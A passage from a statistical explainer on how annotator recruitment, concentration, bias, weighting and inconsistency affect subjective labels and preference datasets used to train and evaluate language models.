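The simplest remedy is a quota for each item. A project could reserve one of five places for the 13% group, which raises the chance of including a member from 50% to 100%. The group then supplies 20% of the labels, so a plain average would be centred on 48% in the worked example instead of 45.2%. Weighting corrects this by giving the member's label 13% of the weight and the other four labels 87%. The standard error of the weighted average is 21.9 points, about the same as the 22.3 points for five random people. Weighting reduces precision more when a project oversamples a group more heavily.

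Reserving a place for a group member has little effect if the project then takes a majority vote. In the same example, a panel of five votes "toxic" 32% of the time without any members and 46% of the time with one. The panel with one member therefore still votes against the view that 80% of the group holds more often than not. One label is also poor evidence of the group's opinion, since even labels from five members per item would estimate it with a standard error of 18 points.

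Having five group members label every item would be expensive, so it makes sense to send them the items where their background is most likely to matter. Suppose 500 comments in a dataset of 10,000 concern a group that makes up 5% of the population. With random recruitment, each comment would need 100 labels to include five members on average, or 50,000 labels for all 500 comments. Sending the comments directly to members would take 2,500 labels. Maurer and colleagues recommend a similar approach, for example having many women of different backgrounds label comments that contain slurs against women.

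To do this, a project has to know which items concern which group. A classifier that Fleisig and colleagues built for their 2023 study identified the target groups exactly for 58 of 100 comments and at least partly for 81. It would probably do worse on coded language that only insiders recognise, where insiders' labels are most valuable.

Much of the burden also falls on members of small groups. Suppose 1,000 people label 10,000 items, with five labels per item, one of which must come from a group that makes up 1% of the pool. The group's ten members would each label 1,000 items, while everyone else would label about 40. If the project sends them only the comments about their group, they have less work but may spend all of it reading attacks on people like themselves. Goyal and colleagues limited this exposure by choosing comments so that a toxicity detector rated no more than about 30% of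 them as toxic. They also gave annotators a chatroom where they could support one another.

In their position paper, Fleisig and colleagues warn that such work can place an undue burden on minoritised groups, especially if they don't get a better service in return. They also note a trade-off between detailed data and privacy. In the 2023 study, fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of survey and demographic answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a combination could often single out one person. In countries that persecute a group, its members may not be able to identify themselves safely.

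Finally, the project has to decide how much the members' labels should count. A platform that wants to know whether a comment demeans a group might reasonably ask only members of that group. If it is setting rules for all its users, it may prefer the weighted average and publish the group's result beside it.

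## What happens when a few annotators supply most of the labels?

When a different random panel labels each comment, the panels' errors mostly cancel in the dataset's average, but they don't when the same people label every item, as six people did with the Brexit tweets.

Suppose three people label all 1,000 comments in a dataset, and on average they rate toxicity half a point higher than the population would. The dataset's average is then half a point too high. If the same three people label another 1,000 comments, the error stays the same. An annotator's stable tendency to label higher or lower than other people is called an annotator effect, and offsetting it requires labels from other annotators.

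In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own benchmark, which had this problem. Eight language models had summarised 290 Bangla sentences in emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated every summary from 1 to 5 for how well it captured the sentence's emotion, which made 6,960 ratings. The three speakers' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31.

If those were 6,960 independent ratings, their overall average would have a standard error of about 0.016 points. But if the three speakers are a random draw from a larger population, the differences between their averages imply a standard error of about 0.44 points, nearly 28 times as large. (An estimate based on three people is rough, but it would have to be wildly wrong to change the conclusion.)

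### Which errors shrink with more labels?

In a dataset of N items with K labels each, every label is the sum of the overall population average, an item effect (how far the item's population average lies from the overall one), an annotator effect, and a residual. The residual covers everything else, such as a person's particular reaction to one comment or a misclick.

Now average all NK labels. Each item effect counts for 1/N of the result and each residual for 1/(NK). An annotator's effect counts for s, that person's share of all the labels. The variances add as they did for a single panel, with each weight squared, so the variance of the dataset average has three parts:

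$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N} + \sigma_{\text{annotator}}^2 \sum_j s_j^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{residual}}^2}{NK}$$

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, proves a more general version in which items can have different numbers of labels.

The item part matters only if the N items represent a wider set, such as all the comments on a platform. The residual part shrinks with every additional label.

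If A people each supply the same number of labels, each has a share of 1/A, the squared shares add up to 1/A, and the annotator part is σ²/A, where σ² is the variance of annotator effects. The annotator part doesn't depend on the number of labels, so ten times as many labels from the same people leave it unchanged while cutting the residual part to a tenth.

### The effective number of annotators

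When people label unequal amounts, the sum of squared shares is larger than 1/A. Its inverse is the effective number of annotators, the number of equally active people who would give the same annotator-related error:

$$A_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Suppose 50 annotators supply 10,000 labels. Five of them supply 15% each, and the other 45 split the remaining 25% equally, or about 56 labels each. The squared shares of the five busiest add up to 0.1125, and those of the other 45 add up to 0.0014. The effective number of annotators is 1 divided by the sum of these, 1/0.1139, or about 9.

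To see what this does to the whole error, suppose annotator effects make up 10% of the variance of individual labels and the other 90% is independent from label to label, as it would be with one label per item. As a fraction of the variance of a single label, the variance of the average is 0.1 × 0.1139 + 0.9/10,000, or 0.0115. An average of 87 independent labels has the same variance. With equal shares, the 10,000 labels would be worth about 480 independent ones. (With five labels on each of 2,000 items, both figures are a little lower.)

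A million labels in the same unequal proportions would be worth about 88. Bringing in more people helps much more, as the last column shows:

| Share of label variance due to annotators | 50 people, five of whom supply 75% | 50 people, equal shares | 1,000 people, 10 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 420 | 2,010 | 8,470 |
| 10% | 87 | 480 | 5,260 |
| 20% | 44 | 245 | 3,570 |
| 30% | 29 | 165 | 2,700 |

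Treating the labels as independent makes the estimated standard error far too small. If individual labels have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the usual formula gives the average of 10,000 labels a standard error of 0.012 points. In the unequal example where differences between annotators account for 10% of the variance, the actual standard error is 0.13 points.

Owen's example is a set of more than 100 million Netflix film ratings, in which popular films correspond to prolific annotators. His figures imply an effective number of about 1,800 films. *Efficient moment calculations for variance components in large unbalanced crossed random effects* (2016) gives the actual number as about 18,000, and notes that the 100 million ratings may be worth only about 2,000 independent ones for statistics dominated by differences between films.

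When a few annotators supply most of the labels, the label on any single item isn't necessarily worse. If the five busiest annotators are typical of the population, a panel with three of them is as good as any other panel of the same size. But with five labels per item, each of those five people labels three quarters of all the items, so the panels make similar errors.

### The same problem in surveys

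Survey researchers deal with a milder version of this problem. People who talk to the same interviewer tend to give slightly similar answers, perhaps because of the interviewer's tone or how hard the interviewer presses for a reply. If each interviewer conducts m interviews and interviewers account for a share ρ of the variance in answers, the variance of the survey's average is larger than it would be with independent answers by this factor:

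$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Statisticians call the factor a design effect. With 50 interviews each and a ρ of 1%, it is 1.49, so 1,000 interviews are worth about 670. The formula also fits the example with equal shares, where m is 200 and ρ is 10%. The factor is then 20.9, so 10,000 labels are worth about 480.

Annotator effects are likely to be larger than interviewer effects, because an interviewer only influences other people's answers, while an annotator supplies the answers. A closer comparison is a poll in which one respondent fills in 1,500 questionnaires. An interviewer effect is also always an error, whereas an annotator effect may be one person's sincere opinion, counted as if hundreds of people held it.

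### How large are annotator effects in practice?

In Sadab and Sakhawat's benchmark, differences between the three raters accounted for 22% of the total variation in ratings, while differences between the eight models accounted for 0.7%. Three raters are too few to show how large annotator effects usually are, but the figures from other datasets are similar or smaller.

*iNews* (2025) measured how strongly news items aroused people's emotions. The content of the news explained 13.1% of the variance in ratings. Adding extensive information about the annotators raised this to 28.6%, and a model that used each annotator's identity instead reached 31.7%. Stable differences between people therefore seem to account for roughly 19% of the variance, more than the content of the news does.

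*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that facts about annotators explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance in labels across ten subjective datasets. The full effect of annotators is probably larger, because people with the same background can still differ in how strict they are. But it can also be small. In the study of sexism labels described earlier, annotators and everything else besides differences between tweets accounted for only 8% of the variation.

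So the 10% in the worked example is a moderate assumption. The formula also assumes that prolific annotators are a random draw from the same population as everyone else, which is harder to check. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) warns that the most active people may have systematically more variable ratings, which can bias the estimated error.

Prolific annotators may also differ on average from the rest, which would be selection bias. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) describes a project that paid people to goad a chatbot into saying something offensive. The workers who went on to complete the most tasks were already more successful on their first one, so practice can't explain the difference. This shows that prolific workers can be unusual from the start, although it is evidence about a skill, not about opinions.

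### Strictness and taste

An annotator who is equally strict about everything doesn't bias a comparison between two models if they rate both equally often, because the strictness cancels out. But an annotator's preference for a particular feature still affects the comparison if one model produces more of that feature. In Sadab and Sakhawat's benchmark, each additional emoji in a summary raised one speaker's rating by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, and had no clear effect on the third's. Models that produced more emojis therefore tended to get higher scores, mostly because of one speaker.

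Leaving out one of the three speakers changed the winning model in two of the three cases. Claude 3 Haiku came first when one speaker was left out and last when another was. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the speakers as a sample from a larger population, none of the differences between models was statistically significant. They also calculated that no number of additional sentences would make the ranking reliable with three raters. With the existing 290 sentences, a reliable ranking would require 27 raters.

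This matters for preference datasets, in which people choose the best of two or more chatbot answers. Annotators can consistently favour long or cautious answers, even though they can't be strict or lenient when they are only comparing answers. If a few annotators make most of the choices, a model trained on those choices can learn their preferences.

### When a few people write the dataset

Fleisig and colleagues cite *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) for their claim about prolific annotators. The study covers three language-understanding datasets written by crowdworkers. For MNLI, one of the datasets that Nie and colleagues relabelled, workers wrote the statements to be judged. For OpenBookQA they wrote multiple-choice questions based on a scientific fact, and for CommonsenseQA they wrote questions linking two everyday concepts.

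A small group wrote most of the examples in two of the three datasets. One of OpenBookQA's 84 writers wrote 24% of it. The five most productive of CommonsenseQA's 132 writers wrote 17.1, 14.5, 13.8, 13.6 and 10.8% of it. The squares of these five shares add up to 0.0995, and 1/0.0995 is about 10, so the 132 writers count as at most about 10 equally productive ones.

Geva and colleagues ran a series of experiments with BERT, a language model that was strong at the time:

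- They told the model who had written each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).
- They trained the model to recognise the five most productive writers from their text. It did this well for CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.91, and poorly for MNLI, with scores below 0.5.
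- They tested the model on examples by people whose work it had never seen, using five groups of five less productive writers for each dataset. Compared with a random split of the same size, accuracy on OpenBookQA fell in all five cases, by 12 to 23 percentage points. Results for the other two datasets were mixed, with drops of up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

The 23-point drop was measured on only about 44 test questions, so its exact size is uncertain. But all five results were drops of at least 12 points, which is hard to explain by chance.

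To check whether some people simply write harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out all the examples by one of the most productive writers, then moved 10 to 30% of them into the training data. If the questions were just hard, a few more examples shouldn't have helped much. But accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all of the top five writers in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had evidently learned how particular people write. Accuracy hardly changed for MNLI. Geva and colleagues conclude that the people who write a test set should not also write the training set.

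These annotators wrote examples rather than rating opinions, so the study supports the claim about opinions only indirectly. A model can learn much more from a person's phrasing than from their choice between "toxic" and "not toxic". Someone who wrote a quarter of a dataset may have strongly influenced its style without biasing its answers towards any view.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *You Are What You Annotate*. They trained models to predict each person's labels, with and without a learned representation of that person. Adding the representation raised accuracy from about 63% to 70% on the emotion dataset GoEmotions, but by at most about two points on MultiDomain-Agreement, the set of offensive tweets from the first section. Labels therefore also reflect who gave them, but how strongly depends on the task.

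### How concentrated are rating and preference datasets?

Several influential human-feedback datasets relied on small groups of annotators. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, 56 contractors wrote demonstrations and compared answers, and five of them provided around half of the data.

Anthropic took a similar approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers had Mechanical Turk workers chat with a model and pick the more helpful, or in some tasks the more harmful, of two answers. After noticing that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, the researchers assessed those workers, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with the ones they selected. The researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd",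 which is difficult with effectively about 30 people.

The effective numbers below are upper limits. They assume that everyone outside the top group contributed equally and, for the last two rows, that everyone within it did too:

| Dataset | Annotators | Share of the most prolific | Effective number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 380 | 5 people wrote 22% | 67 |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5 people wrote 53% | 12 |
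| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 5 people wrote 70% | 10 |
| *WebGPT* | 56 | 5 people supplied about 50% | 18 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | about 20 people supplied about 80% | 31 |

The last row combines two sources. The 80% figure comes from Anthropic's paper and may describe an early stage of the project. The count of 115 comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026).

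Projects that depend on volunteers can be just as uneven. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), a public collection with 461,292 quality ratings, reports that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the collection. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson had 170 mostly unpaid people judge Icelandic blog comments. The mean was 113.7 labels per person but the median was 27.5, so the more active half supplied at least 88% of the labels. In *Aya Dataset* (2024), a multilingual collection of written and edited examples, one person produced everything in Zulu and another everything in Sindhi, so the effective number of annotators in each of those languages is 1.

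Other projects have spread the work among many more people. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries for a preference dataset called Community Alignment. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249. Each conversation had at most four comparisons, so nobody supplied more than about 0.4% of the data, and the effective number of annotators is at least 230. It is probably far higher, because the average of 65 comparisons per person is close to the median of 67.

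PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, had 1,500 annotators, who had a median of six conversations each. Three of the four harmful-language datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed had between 1,385 and 10,958 annotators, with an average of about 13 to 32 labels per annotator.

The average number of labels per annotator doesn't show how evenly the work was divided. GoEmotions had 82 annotators who averaged about 2,361 labels each. Deng and colleagues report that more than two thirds of them labelled over 2,000 examples, so the work was divided fairly evenly within a small group. CommitmentBank, a language inference dataset, had 496 annotators who averaged only 24 examples each, yet a small group did most of the labelling. A dataset's makers could show how concentrated the work was by publishing the effective number of annotators, which is simple to calculate.

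### Capping the number of labels per person

The obvious remedy is to cap the number of labels one person may give, and even a loose cap helps. In the worked example, the five busiest annotators gave 1,500 labels each. A cap of 1,000 would double the effective number of annotators from 9 to 18, and a cap of 500 would raise it to 40. Having everyone give exactly 200 labels would raise it only to 50.

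However, a cap leaves more work for other people. With a limit of 500, the 45 less active annotators would have to give 167 labels each instead of 56. If they don't want to, the project has to recruit more people, which can be expensive if the task needs training. Community Alignment's annotators each completed ten training tasks, and the project removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

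Quality checks took even more time for *WebGPT*. Every contractor who compared answers did about 100 comparisons that the researchers had also done. Each comparison took about ten minutes, so the checks took around 17 hours per person. A cap of 100 comparisons per contractor would have left no room for any others.

Low caps also make it harder to learn about individual annotators. *dopanim* (2024), a set of photographs of animals that are easily mistaken for one another, deliberately used few annotators with many labels each, because spreading a fixed budget over many people leaves too few labels to study anyone's behaviour in depth. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated how reliable each annotator was in the MultiPref preference dataset. Most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, and the very low ones belonged mainly to people who had labelled too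 little for the method to assess them.

If the aim is to estimate a dataset's average, weighting can give most of the benefit of a cap. A researcher can average each person's labels first and then average the 50 results, instead of averaging all 10,000 labels directly. The averages of the 45 less active people are noisy, but this noise largely cancels. In the worked example, the data would then be equivalent to about 436 independent labels, up from 87 and close to the 480 that equal shares would give.

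Weighting works only if the project assigned items at random and published who gave each label. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's dataset doesn't identify individual annotators, so outside researchers can't reweight it. Weighting also doesn't change the labels on individual items. In the example, three quarters of those labels still come from the same five people, while a cap would change who labelled the items.

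### The case for a few skilled annotators

Some developers prefer a small team. The case for one is strongest when the task has correct answers or needs expertise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers chose the better of two summaries and researchers checked their choices. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement from 72% to 77%. If a skilled annotator is about as accurate as three ordinary ones together, hiring that person may well be cheaper than hiring all three.

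Greater annotator skill does little to make the average opinion in a dataset more precise. In the worked example, the residual part accounts for less than 1% of the variance of the average. If all 50 annotators became perfectly careful and consistent, the data would be equivalent to 88 independent labels instead of 87.

Selecting people for consistency also requires a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much people's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random answers. Most people were more consistent than chance, but the scores formed a continuous range with no separate group of bad annotators. Careful recruitment doesn't remove these differences. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimated reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70 in HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from a small, curated group.

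Consistency is the wrong criterion for judging annotators when the labels are opinions. Someone who finds every joke offensive is as consistent as someone who finds none offensive. Five such people could produce very consistent labels with an average far from the population's.

The choice therefore depends on whether annotators are applying a rule or giving their own views. If they are applying a rule, an annotator effect is a misreading of the guidelines, which is easier to find and correct among five people than among 500. If they are giving their own views, training cannot make five people representative, so a cap or weighting is worth the effort.

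OpenAI tried to check whether a small team's preferences would carry over to other people. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), it hired about 40 contractors, screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, and a separate group who produced none of the training data. Members of the main team agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and those in the separate group 77.3%. Geva and colleagues advise testing a model on people who didn't train it, as OpenAI did here, which can reveal whether the model has picked up one team's habits. But high agreement among contractors doesn't show that their preferences match those of the people who will use the model.

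## When does adding annotators stop bringing the average closer to the population?

Because selection bias doesn't shrink as a panel grows, there is a panel size beyond which it outweighs sampling error.

### The break-even panel size

Let b be the selection bias, meaning the pool's average minus the population's. A panel's total error is its distance from the pool's average plus b. Square that sum and average it over many random panels. The cross term vanishes, because the panels' distances from the pool's average are zero on average, and the mean squared error is:

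$$MSE = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of labels within the pool. The two parts are equal when K = σ²/b².

Suppose 70% of the pool would call a comment toxic, so σ² is 0.21. If the population's figure is five points higher or lower, the break-even panel has 0.21/0.0025 = 84 people. If it is ten points away, the break-even panel has 21. The typical (root-mean-square) errors, in percentage points, are:

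| Labels (K) | No bias | Pool off by 5 points | Pool off by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.5 | 26.9 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 21.1 | 22.8 |
| 21 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| 84 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 10.1 |

With five labels, a ten-point bias in the annotator pool adds only about two points to the typical error. The bias would have to be about 20 points to matter as much as chance. Labels beyond the break-even size, where bias and chance contribute equally, still help, but even an unlimited number would reduce the typical error by only another 29%.

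Averaging over a large dataset reduces chance error but not a bias that the annotator pool shows on every item. If five different people label each of 1,000 comments like this one, the standard error of the overall average is about 0.65 points, but a five-point bias is still five points if the pool errs in the same direction on every comment. The main source of error is therefore usually chance for a single item with three to five labels, and pool bias for the average of a large dataset.

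There are two exceptions. If a pool is too strict about insults and too lenient about slurs, the biases could cancel, making the overall average right even though the averages for both kinds of comment are wrong. Chance also matters again if a few people supply most of the labels. In the earlier example where five people supplied 75% of 10,000 labels, the standard error for labels like these would be about five points, as large as the bias.

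### Meng's identity for samples that aren't random

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of any sample's average, random or not. Imagine a list of all M people in the population with the label each would give. Next to each name is a 1 if the sample includes that person and a 0 if it doesn't. Let ρ be the correlation between these ones and zeros and the labels. If the sample has K people, its average differs from the population's by:

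$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{M-K}{K}} \times \sigma$$

The formula follows from algebra alone. The sample's average minus the population's average equals the covariance between inclusion and labels, divided by the fraction of people included. That covariance equals their correlation times their standard deviations.

Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The correlation ρ is positive if people who would give high labels are more likely to be in the sample. The square root falls to zero as the sample approaches the whole population. The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of labels across the population.

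In a random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√M. This cancels the M under the square root and leaves the usual standard error, σ/√K, so the size of the population hardly matters for random panels. When people choose whether to take part, ρ need not be that small. If ρ stays the same while the population grows, the ratio of the error to the standard error of a random sample of the same size grows in proportion to √M.

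A panel of five is still no worse for a large country than for a town. When a small panel comes from a pool with bias b, ρ averages about (b/σ)√(K/M), so M cancels again and the expected error is b. The identity matters more for big samples, because they look far more informative than they are.

Meng imagines combining the polls before the 2016 US presidential election into one sample of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters. Suppose half of all voters support a candidate, and 0.95% of supporters respond but 1.05% of everyone else does. The correlation between supporting the candidate and responding is only −0.005, but the candidate's share in the sample is 47.5% instead of 50%. This error of 2.5 percentage points is typical of a random sample of 400 people.

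That 400 is the break-even size again, 0.25/0.025². Once a sample is so large that chance no longer matters, its average is about as accurate as the average of σ²/b² random members of the population. On the 70:30 comment, a million annotators from a pool that is five points off therefore give an average about as accurate as one from 84 random members.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) applied the identity to surveys that could be checked against official vaccination counts. In May 2021, a survey of about 250,000 Facebook users a week overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. A poll that month of about 1,000 people, from a panel recruited by randomly sampling postal addresses, was off by about four points. The Facebook survey's April estimate was only as accurate as would be expected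 from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

Large samples also give a false sense of precision when the labels are biased, which Meng describes as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With five labels and a five-point bias, the usual 95% interval is so wide that it includes the population's figure almost as often as it should. With 5,000 labels from different people, the same bias is nearly eight standard errors, and the interval almost never includes the population's figure.

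### Who is in today's annotation pools?

There is no official count of how many people find a comment toxic, so researchers rarely know b for an annotation task. They more often report who the annotators were.

Papers still cite the 2016 Pew figures on Mechanical Turk, which describe one platform a decade ago. A later sample from the same platform was still far from the US population. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) surveyed US Mechanical Turk workers in December 2022 and kept 837 after quality checks. Of these, 62% were aged 25 to 34 and only 0.6% were 65 or older. Two thirds had a four-year degree as their highest qualification, and another 14% had a professional degree.

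Samples from Prolific, another platform for paid online studies, show some of the same patterns. In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), 83 participants from December 2023 were younger and more educated than the US population, and only 3.4% were Hispanic. *SCOOTER* (2025), which recruited internationally, also had a young sample, with noticeably too many South Africans. These figures come from particular studies, so another project on Prolific could get a different mix of people.

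A skewed pool may still give unbiased labels, since young graduates might label a comment the same way as everyone else. Comparing answers is more informative than comparing demographics, and Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) did this in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. In late 2024 they gave the same survey about AI to 1,510 Americans through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option and to 1,099 from panels that the polling company Ipsos had matched to the census on more characteristics.

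The Prolific sample matched the census well on age and sex, but 8% were Hispanic, compared with 19% in the census. About 51% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39% of the Ipsos sample. Prolific users were also more liberal and less religious, and 64% had talked to a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

The answers differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items, even after weighting to census figures. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample. If the Ipsos figure were right, the break-even panel for this question would have about 30 people.

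The Ipsos figure may be wrong too, because that sample also came from panels filled to quotas rather than by random selection. Heavy users of online platforms are also especially likely to have unusual opinions about AI. The nine-point gap therefore illustrates what can happen, but it doesn't measure the typical bias in toxicity labels.

### Weighting labels to match the population

A team that knows its annotators' backgrounds can give more weight to labels from groups that are underrepresented in the pool. The simplest weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool.

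In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on simulated annotators. Their population was split evenly between group A and group B, and group B was more likely to find tweets offensive. Each tweet in the skewed dataset had six labels from A and three from B. The weights are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for B, so a label from B counts twice as much. Eckman and colleagues got the same effect by including each B label twice in the training data.

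Models trained on the adjusted data predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as models trained on a balanced dataset. The accuracy of their yes/no answers hardly changed. For hate speech, which was rarer, the adjustment didn't help on the full set of tweets but showed signs of helping on the most divisive ones.

Unequal weights make an average less precise. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size gives the number of equally weighted labels that would have the same precision:

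$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With six labels of weight 1 and three of weight 2, the formula gives 12²/18 = 8. The average of the nine labels is therefore as precise as an average of eight equally weighted labels, even though the duplicated dataset appears to have twelve. The formula has the same form as the effective number of annotators, with weights in place of shares of the work. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, from Statistics Canada, notes that Kish's 1965 measure covers only the effect of unequal weights, and that unequal weights can improve precision in some survey designs.

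Weighting can make the estimate for one item slightly worse while making the dataset's average much better. Suppose 40% of group A and 60% of group B would call a tweet offensive. The population figure is 50%, but the unweighted average is centred on 46.7%. For one tweet with nine labels, weighting raises the typical error from 16.7 points to 17.3. For the average of 1,000 such tweets, each labelled by nine different people, weighting lowers the typical error from 3.4 points to 0.5.

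Weighting also can't supply the views of a group missing from a panel, because there are no labels from that group to weight. Every tweet in Eckman and colleagues' simulation had labels from both groups, so the problem never arose. If a project drew random panels of three from the same pool, 30% of the panels would have nobody from B.

This can also distort the dataset's average. If the project weights each panel separately and then averages the results, group B gets 44% of the weight instead of 50%. Weighting all the labels together restores the 50%.

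The simulation was also favourable because Eckman and colleagues knew exactly which characteristic affected the labels. Pauketat and colleagues could not explain most of the gaps between their samples using age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. For moral concern about AI, 96% of the gap came from factors outside their model. On several other measures, the five characteristics predicted a gap in the opposite direction.

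The vaccine surveys had the same problem. The US Census Bureau's survey collected about 75,000 responses per round and weighted them by education and race, but it still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points in May 2021. Its weights varied so much that they alone more than quadrupled the variance. A project in this situation loses precision and still has a large bias.

### When the same person gives a different answer

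So far we have assumed that each person has one fixed opinion about each item. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 16 people on Prolific label the same items twice, two weeks apart. For each of four tasks, it used 50 items chosen because the original annotators had disagreed about them.

| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement with one's own earlier label |
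|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Natural language inference | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |

People agreed with themselves only slightly more often than they agreed with one another. On offensive language, two people's labels for the same item differed 31.7% of the time, and one person's two labels for the same item differed 25.6% of the time. The chance that two labels differ is proportional to the variance, so about 81% of the variance in individual labels (25.6/31.7) came from inconsistency within people and the other 19% from stable differences between them.

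Those shares probably don't apply to ordinary items, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose contentious ones and had few annotators. But the agreement figure is close to the 74.5% they report from an earlier hate speech study, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023).

Adding annotators averages out this inconsistency if people's answers vary equally in both directions around their usual view. The standard error formula needs no correction, because σ already includes both kinds of variation. Asking the same people again also helps, but less than asking new people. With the offensive-language figures, the standard error is 17.8 points for five people who label the item once, 13.7 if the same five label it twice, and 12.6 for ten people who label it once.

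Inconsistency affects what a split vote means. One round of labels can't show whether a three-to-two vote comes from a population with two firm opinions or from people who are all unsure and might answer differently next week.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some inconsistent answers from annotators don't express an opinion. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its responses.) One annotator in the PRISM preference dataset rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with a stable preference.

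They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They report that when the same person rated two similar prompts, the ratings differed by at least 15 points 36% of the time. But four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning, so some of those gaps were reasonable. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

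More worryingly, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. If unstable answers lean towards "harmless", adding more annotators who answer the same way won't remove that bias.

Part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the measure of consistency itself. The measure depends partly on how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, so someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 will look consistent. If so, removing inconsistent annotators could create selection bias by excluding people with more lenient or more finely graded views. It also leaves smaller panels, whose majorities are more likely to change by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better models.

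### Why careless labels don't average out

Careless annotators can bias the average as well as add random noise. If a share c of annotators don't read the item and say "yes" with probability q, the expected average moves from the population share p to (1 − c)p + cq, which is a bias of c(q − p). Suppose 90% of people would call a comment toxic, but 10% of annotators flip a coin. As more people label the comment, the average approaches 86% instead of 90%. Coin flips bias the average unless the population is evenly split.

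Real careless respondents often don't answer at random. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 US adults who had signed up to take online polls. The survey included four questions to which almost nobody could truthfully answer yes, such as whether they had visited the International Space Station or used a made-up social media platform. About 18% of respondents answered yes to at least one.

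These answers leaned in particular directions:

- Before any screening, 7% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon experiences. Removing those who failed the trap questions reduced this to 1%.
- Answers were on average seven points more popular when they appeared first in the list. After the same screening, the advantage was three points.
- Respondents who gave nonsensical or otherwise problematic written answers favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 29 points in the 2024 election. In an earlier study about the 2020 election, respondents who said yes to almost everything favoured Joe Biden. Mercer suggests that many of them simply name the winner.

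Annotation projects often accept only workers with good records, so 18% may be too high for them. But the lean towards "yes" would affect a task that asks whether a comment is toxic, and the lean towards the first option would affect a choice between two chatbot answers. Randomising the order of the answers lets the second bias cancel out across many comparisons, although the bias still makes a real preference look weaker.

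Screening can also remove the wrong people. When Mercer kept only respondents whom Pew could match to voter records, the share who said yes to almost everything rose from 7% to 12%, because many honest people had declined to give their names and addresses. An automated screening service worked about as well as the trap questions, but flagged nearly half the sample.

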